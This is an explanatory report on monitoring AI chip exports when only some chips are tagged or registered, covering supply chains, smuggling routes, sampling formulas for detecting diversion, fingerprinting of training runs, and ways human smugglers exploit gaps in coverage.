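# Tracing AI chips when only some of them are tagged

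## AI chips, their route to the buyer, and what tracking them means

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training or running large AI models. It does many simple multiplications at once, and training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together. The best known is the H100, part of the Hopper generation from the American company Nvidia, which has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The United States restricts who may buy such chips, mainly to keep them from companies in China, but some reach China anyway. Officials and researchers therefore want to know where a chip goes after its first sale, chiefly to catch smuggling. A few are also thinking of a future treaty on AI development, which would require much the same information.

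Tracking every chip is expensive, and it may be too late to start for chips that buyers already have. Several proposals and some enforcement practice therefore rely on a sample, with officials tagging or inspecting only some of the chips. How much officials can learn about the rest depends on how chips travel, what identifies them on the way, and who has a reason to keep particular chips out of the sample.

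### From the foundry to the data centre

A chip begins at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs the H100, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it. Advanced chips depend on manufacturing processes below 14 nanometres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the number of plants capable of these at fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023. A packaging firm then joins the processor to its memory and tests the result. Other manufacturers mount it on a board, and a server maker such as Gigabyte, also Taiwanese, builds the boards into servers, commonly with eight chips each. The server goes directly to a large buyer, or through a distributor and perhaps several resellers, and ends up in a data centre, where the operator may use the chips itself or rent out time on them. Smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds.

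Each board has a serial number by the time it leaves the factory, so it is possible to tell one chip from another, but the number may not be recorded at each handover.

US rules set out how foundries and packaging firms should check the chip designers who are their customers. The rules are in *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers and enforces export controls. Foundries and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, and since November 2026 that presumption has been harder to rebut when the designer comes from one of a list of countries. The concern is that the real customer may be hidden from the moment the chips are ordered. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from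 the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that TSMC was under investigation over chips it had made for the Chinese company Huawei. These checks establish who ordered a batch of chips, but they don't track the chips after they ship.

Chip makers and server makers have commercial reasons, such as warranty claims, to know which serial numbers they sold to whom. After the first sale, records quickly become sparse. In June 2025 CNAS was still recommending that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. The November 2026 rule requires a monthly report, but only for shipments to US-headquartered companies in five countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must give the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the processing performance,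 the quantity and the date. The list doesn't include serial numbers, so an official can learn from a report that a company in Malaysia received 2,000 chips in March but still have no way to tell whether a chip found elsewhere is one of them.

*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a 2026 case in which Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a data centre in Shanghai. Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, which it did not name. The public account does not cover how the servers got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

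### What the United States restricts, and why chips leak

The controls date from October 2022 and have changed often. Before November 2026, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that report. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as also covering the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule also requires a licence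 for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives companies from the embargoed countries or Macau more than a set amount of remote computing. That amount is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The one exception for direct sales to China is that, since January 2026, BIS has considered some older chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling the H200, the most capable chip the policy allowed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

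Under the remote-access part of the rule, a data centre that begins renting capacity to a Chinese company can need a new authorisation for chips it installed lawfully. Those chips will still be at the location listed in their export papers, so a scheme that tracks only location will miss the change in use.

Diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid, is profitable because demand for American chips is strong. They perform better than the chips Chinese AI companies can legally buy, are in greater supply, and have more mature software. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. It estimated smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases at $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

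A smuggling route at first looks like a lawful one. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study for the think tank CSIS, divides it into initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port and transshipment, and identifies 11 possible tactics. CNAS modelled two versions of the route. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip makers, and re-export only some of the chips. The second is harder for an inspector to detect because the company has a working data centre with real chips in it. Diversion can also begin inside the United States. US prosecutors allege, in a case Morrison Foerster describes, that one network shipped chips to warehouses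 there, where workers replaced the manufacturer's branding with an invented one and declared the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers".

### Tags

A tag is anything that lets someone recognise a particular chip or server again. The simplest is the serial number, which the maker prints on the board and stores where software can read it. An attached tracker is a separate device, usually with satellite positioning and a mobile connection, fixed to a server or its packaging. A stored key is a secret number sealed inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages so that a distant computer can tell which chip sent them. A physical fingerprint is a measurement of the tiny manufacturing differences between chips, and it works only if someone took the same measurement earlier.

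A tracker in a carton identifies only the carton, and the chips may be separated from it once someone unpacks them. A printed label lasts until somebody peels it off, as the warehouse workers in the prosecutors' account did with the branding. The stored key stays with the chip, but checking it requires the chip to be switched on and able to send a message to a server.

Nvidia already sells chips with such keys, and its Fleet Intelligence software uses them. A small program on the server collects measurements from the chip, and the chip's own certificates sign them. Daily or on demand, a remote Nvidia service compares the result with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia's technical introduction to the service, this signed check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200 at the centre of most smuggling reports from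 2024, can join the monitoring but not the check. The H100's hardware may not be the obstacle, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the chip already contains a protected area that could support a signed statement of location.

### Three questions and three ways to use a sample

Suppose smugglers have diverted 2,000 chips from a stock of 1,000,000, or one in 500. The figures are invented, but 2,000 is a believable size for a single deal. CNAS cites a reported $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or about $50,000 a chip. At that price, the 2,000 diverted chips would be worth $100 million.

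Tracing means finding out where a particular chip is and whose hands it has passed through. This requires a tag on the chip and a record of the handover from each holder. Detection means finding out whether any chips have been diverted, and one chip in the wrong place can be enough to show that. Counting means estimating how many are missing, which is harder than detection because it requires inferring from the chips that were checked to those that weren't. People often confuse these three when they argue about tracking, and a scheme can be good for one and useless for another.

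In sample tagging, officials or makers put a usable tag on part of the stock. If they tag one chip in a hundred at random from a stock of a million, about 20 of the 10,000 tagged chips will be among the 2,000 diverted. They then have about 20 chances to detect the diversion, but they can't trace the other 1,980 chips. To count the diverted chips, they can scale 20 in 10,000 up to 2,000 in a million, but this works only if the smugglers took tagged and untagged chips at the same rate.

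Sample inspection requires a complete chip registry, a database of each chip's identifier, owner and location that is updated with every sale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one and rates it feasible in under a year. Inspectors pick entries at random and check whether the chips are where the registry lists them. If they pick 1,000 from the example stock, about two will be missing on average. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that nobody would have to audit every chip or every seller, because a data centre able to carry out a frontier training run needs so many chips that random audits would "probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion". This argument concerns only detection, and it assumes that the diverted chips were registered in the first place.

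The remaining use is to hide trackers in some of the shipments that officials already suspect, without the recipient's knowledge. If the 2,000 chips travel in ten equal shipments and one contains a tracker, officials can follow 200 chips and, with luck, identify the people who arranged the other nine. The tracked shipments can't be used to estimate how common smuggling is, because officials chose them on suspicion and scaling up from them would make smuggling seem far more common than it is.

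### Partial compliance

The tracking described above assumes that the scheme includes every relevant chip. Coverage is the share of those chips that a scheme includes. Under partial compliance, coverage falls below 100% because some makers, sellers, owners or countries do not tag, register or report their chips, or do so for only some of them. Two schemes with the same coverage can differ greatly in what they find, depending on how the gaps arose.

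Some gaps in the registry are accidental, as when a clerk mistypes a number or a repair shop swaps a board and nobody updates the entry. If one chip in ten drops out of the registry this way, regardless of who owns it, about 1,800 of the 2,000 diverted chips are still in it and detection suffers little. Sloppy records do more harm by causing false alarms. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, 10,000 chips will be missing from their recorded locations for innocent reasons, five times as many as were smuggled, so an empty slot is only weak evidence of smuggling.

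In other cases, the evader chooses which chips escape tracking. If 90% of the million chips are tagged, 100,000 are untagged, and a smuggler who can identify them needs only 2,000, so the tags may detect nothing. The cloud-company front in CNAS's model has a similar freedom, because its owners decide which chips stay on the racks for visitors to see and which go on to China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a chain-of-custody record risks becoming "symbolic rather than operational" without routine and credible verification, and gaps of this kind are the best reason to believe that warning.

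A tracking scheme can also leave out whole sellers or countries. Nvidia's software is the closest thing to a working scheme. Nvidia first offered it as an opt-in tool that customers managed themselves. At the end of November 2026 the company made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States and said it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is fewer than CNAS's very uncertain median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone. The requirement does not cover other customers abroad or other makers' chips. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require some location or inventory mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

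Chips sold before a scheme began leave another gap in coverage. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks states to look for existing stockpiles at home and abroad, and proposes built-in location mechanisms only for the next generation of chips. If 400,000 of the million chips in the example were sold before tagging started, a perfect scheme for new sales reaches 60% coverage, and the number of untracked chips falls only as owners register or retire the old ones. Makers know how many chips they sold, so the size of this gap can be roughly estimated, but nobody has a comparable figure for the gaps that smugglers choose to exploit.

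## Probability models: what a random sample of chips can reveal

Gaps that smugglers choose are hard for any sampling scheme to handle, so it helps to know first how well a scheme works without them. This section assumes for now that the registry lists every chip, that officials pick chips at random, and that checking a diverted chip always exposes it. The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one diverted chip, then depends on the total number of chips, the number diverted, and the number checked.

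### The detection formula

Call the stock N, the number of diverted chips K and the sample n. The easiest route is to work out the chance that the sample misses every diverted chip and subtract it from 1. The first chip an inspector picks is a legitimate one with probability (N − K)/N. If it is, N − 1 chips remain and N − K − 1 of them are legitimate, so the second pick is legitimate with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for n picks. Multiplying all these fractions together gives the chance of missing everything. The product equals C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a: the top counts the samples that contain only legitimate chips, and the bottom counts all possible samples. So the detection probability is

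1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

When n and K are both small beside N, each fraction is close to 1 − K/N, and the whole expression comes very close to

1 − exp(−nK/N)

The sample will contain nK/N diverted chips on average. An average of one gives a 63% chance of detection, because the sample will sometimes contain two or three and sometimes none. An average of 2.3 gives 90%, 3 gives 95% and 4.6 gives 99%.

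In the running example, smugglers have taken 2,000 of 1,000,000 chips, or one in 500. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one diverted chip, officials need a sample that would contain 2.3 of them on average. That takes about 1,150 chips (2.3 × 500), just over 0.1% of the stock. If the smugglers had taken only 100 chips, or one in 10,000, officials would need to check about 23,000 for the same chance.

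A larger stock of chips requires a larger sample. Export officials worry about a quantity, such as enough chips for one large training cluster, and that quantity is a smaller share of a larger stock. If the stock doubles and the quantity stays the same, the sample has to double as well. An opinion poll of a thousand people, by contrast, works about as well in a large country as in a small one, because the pollster wants to know a share.

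### Tagging beforehand or inspecting afterwards

The formula is the same whether officials tag n chips before the smugglers act or inspect n chips after. Written out in factorials, the chance of missing everything is

(N − K)! (N − n)! / [N! (N − K − n)!]

and swapping K with n leaves it unchanged. In one case inspectors draw n chips from a stock that has lost K. In the other, smugglers draw K chips from a stock that has n tags scattered through it. So about 1,150 random tags give the same 90% chance against the loss of 2,000 chips as about 1,150 random inspections.

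The formula works if just one side chooses at random. If officials tag chips at random and smugglers can't tell which ones are tagged, it holds however the smugglers choose, even if they take only the newest chips or everything in one warehouse. It fails if they can recognise untagged chips and take only those.

The two methods give different results over time. An inspector who draws a new sample every year gets another chance to find the same missing chips, so two rounds of 1,150 checks raise the detection probability to 99%. A fixed set of tags that includes none of the 2,000 missing chips will never reveal them, however often officials read the tags. But tags can be monitored continuously, and each new diversion of 2,000 chips has its own 90% chance of being detected. Tags also have to be read. A tracker or stored key can send a signal from a data centre that no official knows about, but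 someone has to go into the building to read a printed serial number.

### When checks make mistakes

Suppose a check on a diverted chip exposes it only half the time, perhaps because the owner has left a convincing replica in the rack. Officials then need twice as many checks, about 2,300 instead of 1,150. In general, if a check exposes a diverted chip with probability q, nq replaces n in the formula.

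Nobody has measured q for AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of verifying exports. It puts on-site inspections and short-notice demands to return a chip in the highest class for effectiveness. It puts tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, bills of lading and warehouse records in the lowest, since a company can forge documents. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement and don't come from tests, but they suggest that checking the papers for 1,150 chips is much less effective than inspecting the chips themselves.

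Checks can also flag chips that were never diverted. If one registry entry in a hundred is wrong for innocent reasons, 1,150 checks would find two or three diverted chips on average, along with 11 or 12 that are misfiled. The 90% figure is therefore the chance that at least one of about 14 flagged chips was diverted, and following up each one still takes time.

A clean result is also easy to over-read. The 90% is the chance that the sample would have caught something if 2,000 chips were missing, not the chance that none are. How much a clean sample should reassure someone depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought a loss of 2,000 chips was as likely as not should lower that probability to about 9%, while someone who was already 90% sure of the loss should lower it only to 47%.

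The second person's starting point is plausible. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. If smugglers had taken 140,000 chips, the median estimate, from a registered stock of 10 million, 1,150 random checks should find about 16 of them. Finding none would be better evidence of a bad registry or deceived inspectors than of honest trade.

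### What a find is worth

Tagging a small random sample of chips is enough to detect a large diversion, but not to trace most of the missing chips. If 1% of the stock is tagged, the chance that a diversion of 2,000 chips includes no tagged ones is about two in a billion, though officials can follow only the 20 or so that carry tags. The share of diverted chips that officials can trace equals the share of all chips that are tagged, whatever the size of the diversion, so tracing half of the missing chips would require tagging half the stock.

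Finding one missing chip reveals more when there is a full registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would make the latest holder in a chip's chain of custody responsible if the chip goes missing. Inspectors could then trace a missing chip to a named company and check everything else registered to that company. If all 2,000 missing chips came from one owner, finding one at random could lead to the full list of missing serial numbers, but not to the chips' current locations.

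Estimating how many chips are missing takes a larger sample than detecting that some are. If 2,000 chips are missing, 10,000 random checks would find about 20 of them, give or take nine, so officials would estimate the total at between 1,100 and 2,900. With the 1,150 checks that are enough for detection, each missing chip found adds about 870 to the estimate. Finding one would give an estimate of 870 and finding four would give 3,500. Both results are quite likely, so a sample sized for detection is close to useless for measuring how much smuggling goes on.

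### Why the tags have to be spread out

These figures assume that officials pick chips one by one from the whole stock. In practice it is much easier to tag a whole consignment while it sits in one warehouse, or to check a whole room once an inspector is there.

In a simple example, the million chips are split into 500 consignments of 2,000, and smugglers divert one whole consignment. If officials tag 10,000 chips at random, each consignment contains about 20 tagged chips, and the scheme almost surely catches the diversion. If they instead tag every chip in five consignments, the scheme catches the diversion only when the smugglers happen to take one of those five, which is 1% of the time. The smugglers take 20 tagged chips on average under either scheme, but under the second they have a 1% chance of taking 2,000 and a 99% chance of taking none.

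The advantage of concentrating tags is that officials can follow the whole consignment if a tagged one is diverted. Someone who cares most about learning a smuggling route from end to end might reasonably accept the low odds of that happening. But concentrating 10,000 tags is a very poor way to find out whether diversion is happening at all.

Officials can also improve on random tagging by putting one tag in each of the 500 consignments. This is certain to catch the loss of any whole consignment, while 500 tags placed at random would catch it only 63% of the time. The gain assumes that smugglers take whole consignments. If they instead skim 200 chips from each of ten consignments, the even spread catches them about 65% of the time, hardly better than random placement.

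### The random chip sampling proposal

*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), first published in *Foreign Policy*, applies this arithmetic to a proposed chip registry. Sellers would register each controlled chip with BIS under its unique factory identifier and report second-hand sales and lost or destroyed chips. BIS would then inspect a sample of chips against those records. The article estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand, the scale a supercomputer needs, and that the programme would cost less than $5 million a year. It does not state the size of the chip stock or how long BIS would take to reach that confidence.

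Fist supplied both that October in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), written with Erich Grunewald. Their formula for the number of inspections is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − K/N)

where p is the confidence required. It is the formula above, solved for n on the assumption that the sample is small beside the stock. With a million controlled chips abroad, which was their estimate for 2023, and 10,000 of them smuggled, 229 inspections give 90%. To have that confidence within any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 a year, which the paper rounds to one chip in every 2,000. At 10 million chips the same rule gives 5,000 a year, so a stock of about that size may lie behind the July figure as well.

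The rule of inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year assumes that 10,000 chips are missing and that a six-month wait is acceptable. If 2,000 were missing, as in the running example, BIS would have to inspect about one chip in 435 each year for the same chance of a find in that time. CNAS chose 10,000 as the size of a large AI training cluster, but says elsewhere in the same paper that smuggling should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year. If 500 chips were missing, 460 inspections a year would have about an 11% chance of finding one within six months.

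The formula also assumes that the 10,000 chips are already gone when the inspections start. If smugglers take them at a steady pace over the six months, early inspections have few missing chips to find, and the chance of detecting the smuggling by the end falls from 90% to about 68%. Getting back to 90% takes roughly three more months of inspections. The delay matters little if the aim is to catch a network eventually, but by then most of the chips may already be in use at their destination.

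BIS could inspect the chips by post. Every two weeks it would draw identifiers from the registry and tell the owners to send those chips at short notice to the nearest of about 30 US commercial offices abroad. Staff there would check the identifier, look for tampering, confirm from the package receipt where the chip came from, and send it back within a day or two. The short deadline is important because an owner whose chip is in China should struggle to get it out and delivered in time. Using the post would also let BIS sample from the whole stock, wherever the chips are, which would be hard for a travelling inspector.

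CNAS put the cost of the full programme at $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, more than twice the July estimate. Almost all of it is fixed, mainly staff for the 30 offices, which weakens the case for small samples more than the paper seems to acknowledge. Once the offices exist, there is little reason to stop at 500 inspections. On a stock of a million chips, the extra $0.9 million would cut the smallest loss that BIS would have a 90% chance of detecting within six months from about 9,200 chips to about 920.

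A better reason for keeping the sample small is the burden on owners, who have to pull working chips out of servers. CNAS argued that this was negligible because, by its estimate, about 100 of every 2,000 data-centre chips fail and need replacing each year, and the programme would add one. Avellar and Grunewald, who revive the proposal with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and delivery to an embassy or consulate, cite a more direct measurement. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre found that technicians replaced about 0.45% a year, or nine in every 2,000. Adding one to nine is still a small increase, but at the rate that catches 2,000 missing chips from a million within six months, inspectors would call in between four and five of every 2,000, about half as many as the centre already replaces.

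The 2026 version also suggests starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. If 100,000 of the million chips were registered in those countries and all 2,000 diverted chips came from there, 115 requests there would have about the same chance of finding a diverted chip as 1,150 spread across all million. If the smugglers bought elsewhere, those 115 requests would find nothing. CNAS recommended a milder form of targeting, with more checks on risky buyers and fewer on trusted cloud companies.

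### Catching training runs instead of missing chips

A similar calculation applies when the chips haven't moved and the worry is what their owner does with them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check that nobody has trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a short fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of the owner's chips, read the fingerprints, and ask the owner for training records that account for them. One fingerprint from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it. In the calculation, the chips used for that run take the place of the diverted chips, hidden among the rest of the owner's stock.

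Shavit's formula for the number of chips s to sample in each inspection period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/aTC)(1 − exp(−fM)))] × M/T

H is the size of the training run in arithmetic operations, a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, and T is the length of the run in days, so the run needs at least H/aT chips. C is the owner's total stock of chips, so H/aTC is the share written as K/N above. Each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average and inspectors sample every M days, so 1 − exp(−fM) is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one fingerprint by the time an inspector picks it. With one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95%. The last factor is M/T because a run that spans several periods faces several rounds of sampling, so each round can be smaller.

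A fingerprint from the first H operations doesn't show a violation, because the developer might have stopped at the limit. The formula's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size, where any fingerprint from the second half does show one.

Shavit's 2023 results for a 90% chance of detection assume that every chip is an H100 and that the training run takes a year. GPT-3 (OpenAI) and PaLM (Google) are real models, and the other rows are projections.

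| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for a one-year run | Checks a year if the stock is 100,000 | Checks a year if the stock is 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
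| Chinchilla, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | more chips than the stock holds | 58 |

A larger training run occupies more chips, so an inspector can check fewer of them to detect it. To look for a run the size of GPT-3 in a stock of 10 million chips, an inspector would have to check nearly a quarter of them every year.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. The estimate assumes a run of about 10²⁵ operations somewhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The run fits on a third as many of these chips as it would on H100s, which makes it harder to find and raises the number of checks needed from 77,200 a year to about 232,000. If one inspector can verify 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had 280 in 2021.

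Both the stock and the largest runs have grown since then. A rough update can use illustrative round numbers, with a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one H100) and a training run of 10²⁷ operations. If inspectors sample in proportion to computing capacity and Shavit's other assumptions hold, the job takes about 3,100 checks a year, or three inspectors. Under these assumptions, the number of checks depends only on the ratio of stock to run size, so a stock twice as large would need twice as many. A run of 10²⁵ operations with the same stock would need about 306,000 checks, more than in 2023. As Shavit expected, frontier runs stay easy to find, while any fixed level of capability becomes harder to police as chips get faster and training gets more efficient.

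Shavit shows that a developer gains almost nothing by trying to hide a run on fewer chips for longer. A run on a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long and goes through ten times as many rounds of sampling, so the average number of incriminating chips that inspectors pick stays the same. Even a run a hundred times longer cuts the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time, in the hope that many will save no fingerprint, helps the inspectors because the same number of fingerprints is spread across more chips.

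Splitting the run among several companies works better for the evader. If an inspector audits only one of them, the share of that company's chips that took part may be tiny. Inspectors can counter this by sampling the whole world's stock as if it had one owner, which is why the staffing figure uses 10 million chips. The scheme also covers only chips with the fingerprinting software. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until there is a reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

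Each of these inspections would also confirm that the owner still has the chip, so the same sample could be used to look for smuggling. But detecting smuggling can require a larger sample. The 3,100 checks that nearly always catch a frontier training run have only about a 14% chance of detecting that 2,000 of the same 40 million chips are missing. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips even if it lasts a year, while a profitable smuggling deal can involve far fewer.

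### Visiting sites

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a 2026 paper by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, proposes that private auditors accredited by BIS carry out inspections. According to the paper, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often.

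That is 420 inspections in six months. If each covered a single chip, the chance of picking one particular chip out of a million would be about 0.04%, so an inspection here has to mean a visit to a site. Random visits have a 95% chance of reaching a given site at least once if sites receive three visits on average, and 420 visits divided by three is 140 sites. The estimate is therefore consistent with a million chips split evenly among about 140 sites, or some 7,100 chips per site. These site figures are reconstructed from the headline rate, and a different mix of site sizes could produce the same rate.

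It also requires that a visit exposes whatever is missing. Grunewald describes the standard visit as counting the servers and picking a small number at random for a closer look. Counting would reveal an empty rack, but only the closer look could reveal a chip removed from inside a server or a dummy server in place of a real one. If an auditor examines 30 chips out of 7,100 and 500 of them are gone, the visit has an 89% chance of finding at least one gap. If a single chip is gone, the chance is about 0.4%. So the 95% is believable for bulk diversion and for missing servers, but not for the single random chip in the headline.

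Real sites vary widely in size, and this affects the rate more than anything else. Suppose half of the million chips sit in ten data centres of 50,000 and the other half in 500 sites of 1,000. If auditors divide the same 420 visits in proportion to chip numbers, each large site gets about 21, far more than it needs, and each small site has a 34% chance of being visited. The chance that auditors visit the site of a randomly chosen diverted chip drops to about two in three. The best possible split of the visits raises that only to about three in four, and the small sites still go unvisited nearly half the time. Reaching 95% overall would take more than 1,100 visits in six months, almost all of them to the small sites.

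## Models of evasion: selective tagging and incomplete participation

Suppose the registry covers only 90% of the million chips, or 900,000, and inspectors make their 1,150 random checks among those. Smugglers again want 2,000 chips. If they buy blindly, about 1,800 of their chips will be registered. That is one in 500 of the registered stock, the same share as under a full registry, so the detection probability stays at 90%. If officials also cut the number of checks by a tenth to match the smaller registry, the probability falls to 87%. But if the smugglers can tell which chips are registered, they will buy all 2,000 from the 100,000 unregistered chips, and the inspectors will find none of them.

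Coverage is the same in both cases. What differs is the share of the diverted chips that come from inside the scheme. With d for that share and c for coverage, the detection probability is approximately

1 − exp(−ndK / cN)

where n is the number of checks, K the number of diverted chips and N the whole stock. For a blind buyer d equals c, the two cancel, and the formula for a complete registry returns. With 90% coverage and 1,150 checks, the results for other buyers are as follows.

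| Registered chips among the 2,000 diverted | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1,800 (a blind buyer) | 90% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 500 | 47% |
| 200 | 23% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 0 | 0% |

Higher coverage doesn't help much by itself. At 99% coverage, 10,000 chips are still unregistered, five times what the smugglers need. They would have to take registered chips only if coverage exceeded 99.8%. The number of unregistered chips for sale matters more. If owners offer only 1,000 of the 100,000 unregistered chips, the smugglers must take their other 1,000 from the registered ones, and the detection probability rises to 72%. Registering the 99,000 chips that nobody is selling would not raise it further.

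Smugglers can also buy covered chips by mistake, and the risk this creates depends on the scheme. If 5% of the 2,000 chips they buy are registered, 1,150 spot checks have only a 12% chance of finding one. If each of the 900,000 covered chips instead carries a working tag that reports its location, a single wrong chip can expose the deal. To have an even chance of moving 2,000 chips without buying a tagged one, the smugglers would have to misjudge fewer than one chip in 2,900.

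A clean set of inspections therefore says nothing about the unregistered chips, and all 100,000 of them could be in China.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply similar reasoning to a treaty. A violator can misuse declared data centres or build secret ones, and will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. They note one exception, that small violations on several routes can add up to a large one. Splitting a violation this way doesn't help against random sampling. If smugglers take 1,000 chips by each of two routes and inspectors sample both at the same rate, the chance of missing both is the same 10% as for 2,000 chips by one route. Splitting does help where inspectors overlook small discrepancies. A company with 100,000 declared chips and a 2% margin of error could hide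 the work of 2,000 of them, and add 2,000 more at a secret site. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each route at half the total that matters.

### Tags that stop reporting

Tags fail, and smugglers can strip or fake them. If only one tag in ten still reports after a diversion, the number of random tags needed rises from 1,150 to 11,500. This calculation should use the survival rate among diverted chips. A trial on honest customers' chips might find that 99% of tags last a year, but that would not show how many keep working after smugglers get the chips.

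The tenfold rule also assumes that each tag survives or fails independently of the others. If nine smuggling networks in ten remove every tag and the tenth removes none, one tag in ten still survives on average, but the detection probability can never exceed 10%, even if officials tag all million chips. When smugglers can reliably remove one kind of tag, more tags of that kind are a waste of money, and a second kind that needs a different method of removal is worth more.

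### What silence means

Officials might treat a tag that stops reporting as evidence of evasion. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that if many chips stopped reporting to avoid giving their location, this would alert the authorities. But chips also stop reporting when they break, lose their network connection or are in storage before installation.

Suppose all of the million chips are tagged and all 2,000 diverted chips go silent. If 1% of the other 998,000 are also silent for harmless reasons, that adds 9,980 silent chips, so about one silent chip in six has been diverted. The share rises to about two in three if the harmless rate is 0.1% and falls to about one in 26 if it is 5%.

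Waiting before investigating silent chips can help, because chips with broken connections usually come back online, unlike smuggled ones. If nine in ten of the chips that went silent for harmless reasons reconnect within a month, about 1,000 of them will still be silent, alongside the 2,000 smuggled chips. But the delay gives smugglers a month's head start.

Rahman's point is stronger when the silent chips belong to one owner. A customer with 2,000 chips and a 1% failure rate should have about 20 silent at a time. Independent faults would practically never silence all 2,000 at once, but a power cut or firewall change could. If the million chips belong to 500 owners with 2,000 each, and 1% of the honest owners lose contact with their whole site in a given month, there will be about five innocent blackouts and one caused by smuggling. Only one alarm in six would be real, but checking them all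 would take six phone calls and perhaps six visits, instead of tracing nearly 12,000 chips. Smugglers can avoid a blackout by taking a few chips from each of many owners, but they would have to involve more people.

How officials respond to ambiguous silences matters as much as how many there are. With five false alarms for every real one, a rule that punished silence automatically would mostly punish owners with faulty network equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then escalating to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt to the data centre and partial penalties. Shavit would open an investigation when one owner reports many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, since an owner evading oversight would report the same thing.

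### When smuggling stops paying

A scheme can deter smuggling without catching every smuggler if smugglers expect to lose more than they gain. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule and who takes the inspector's strategy into account. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field.

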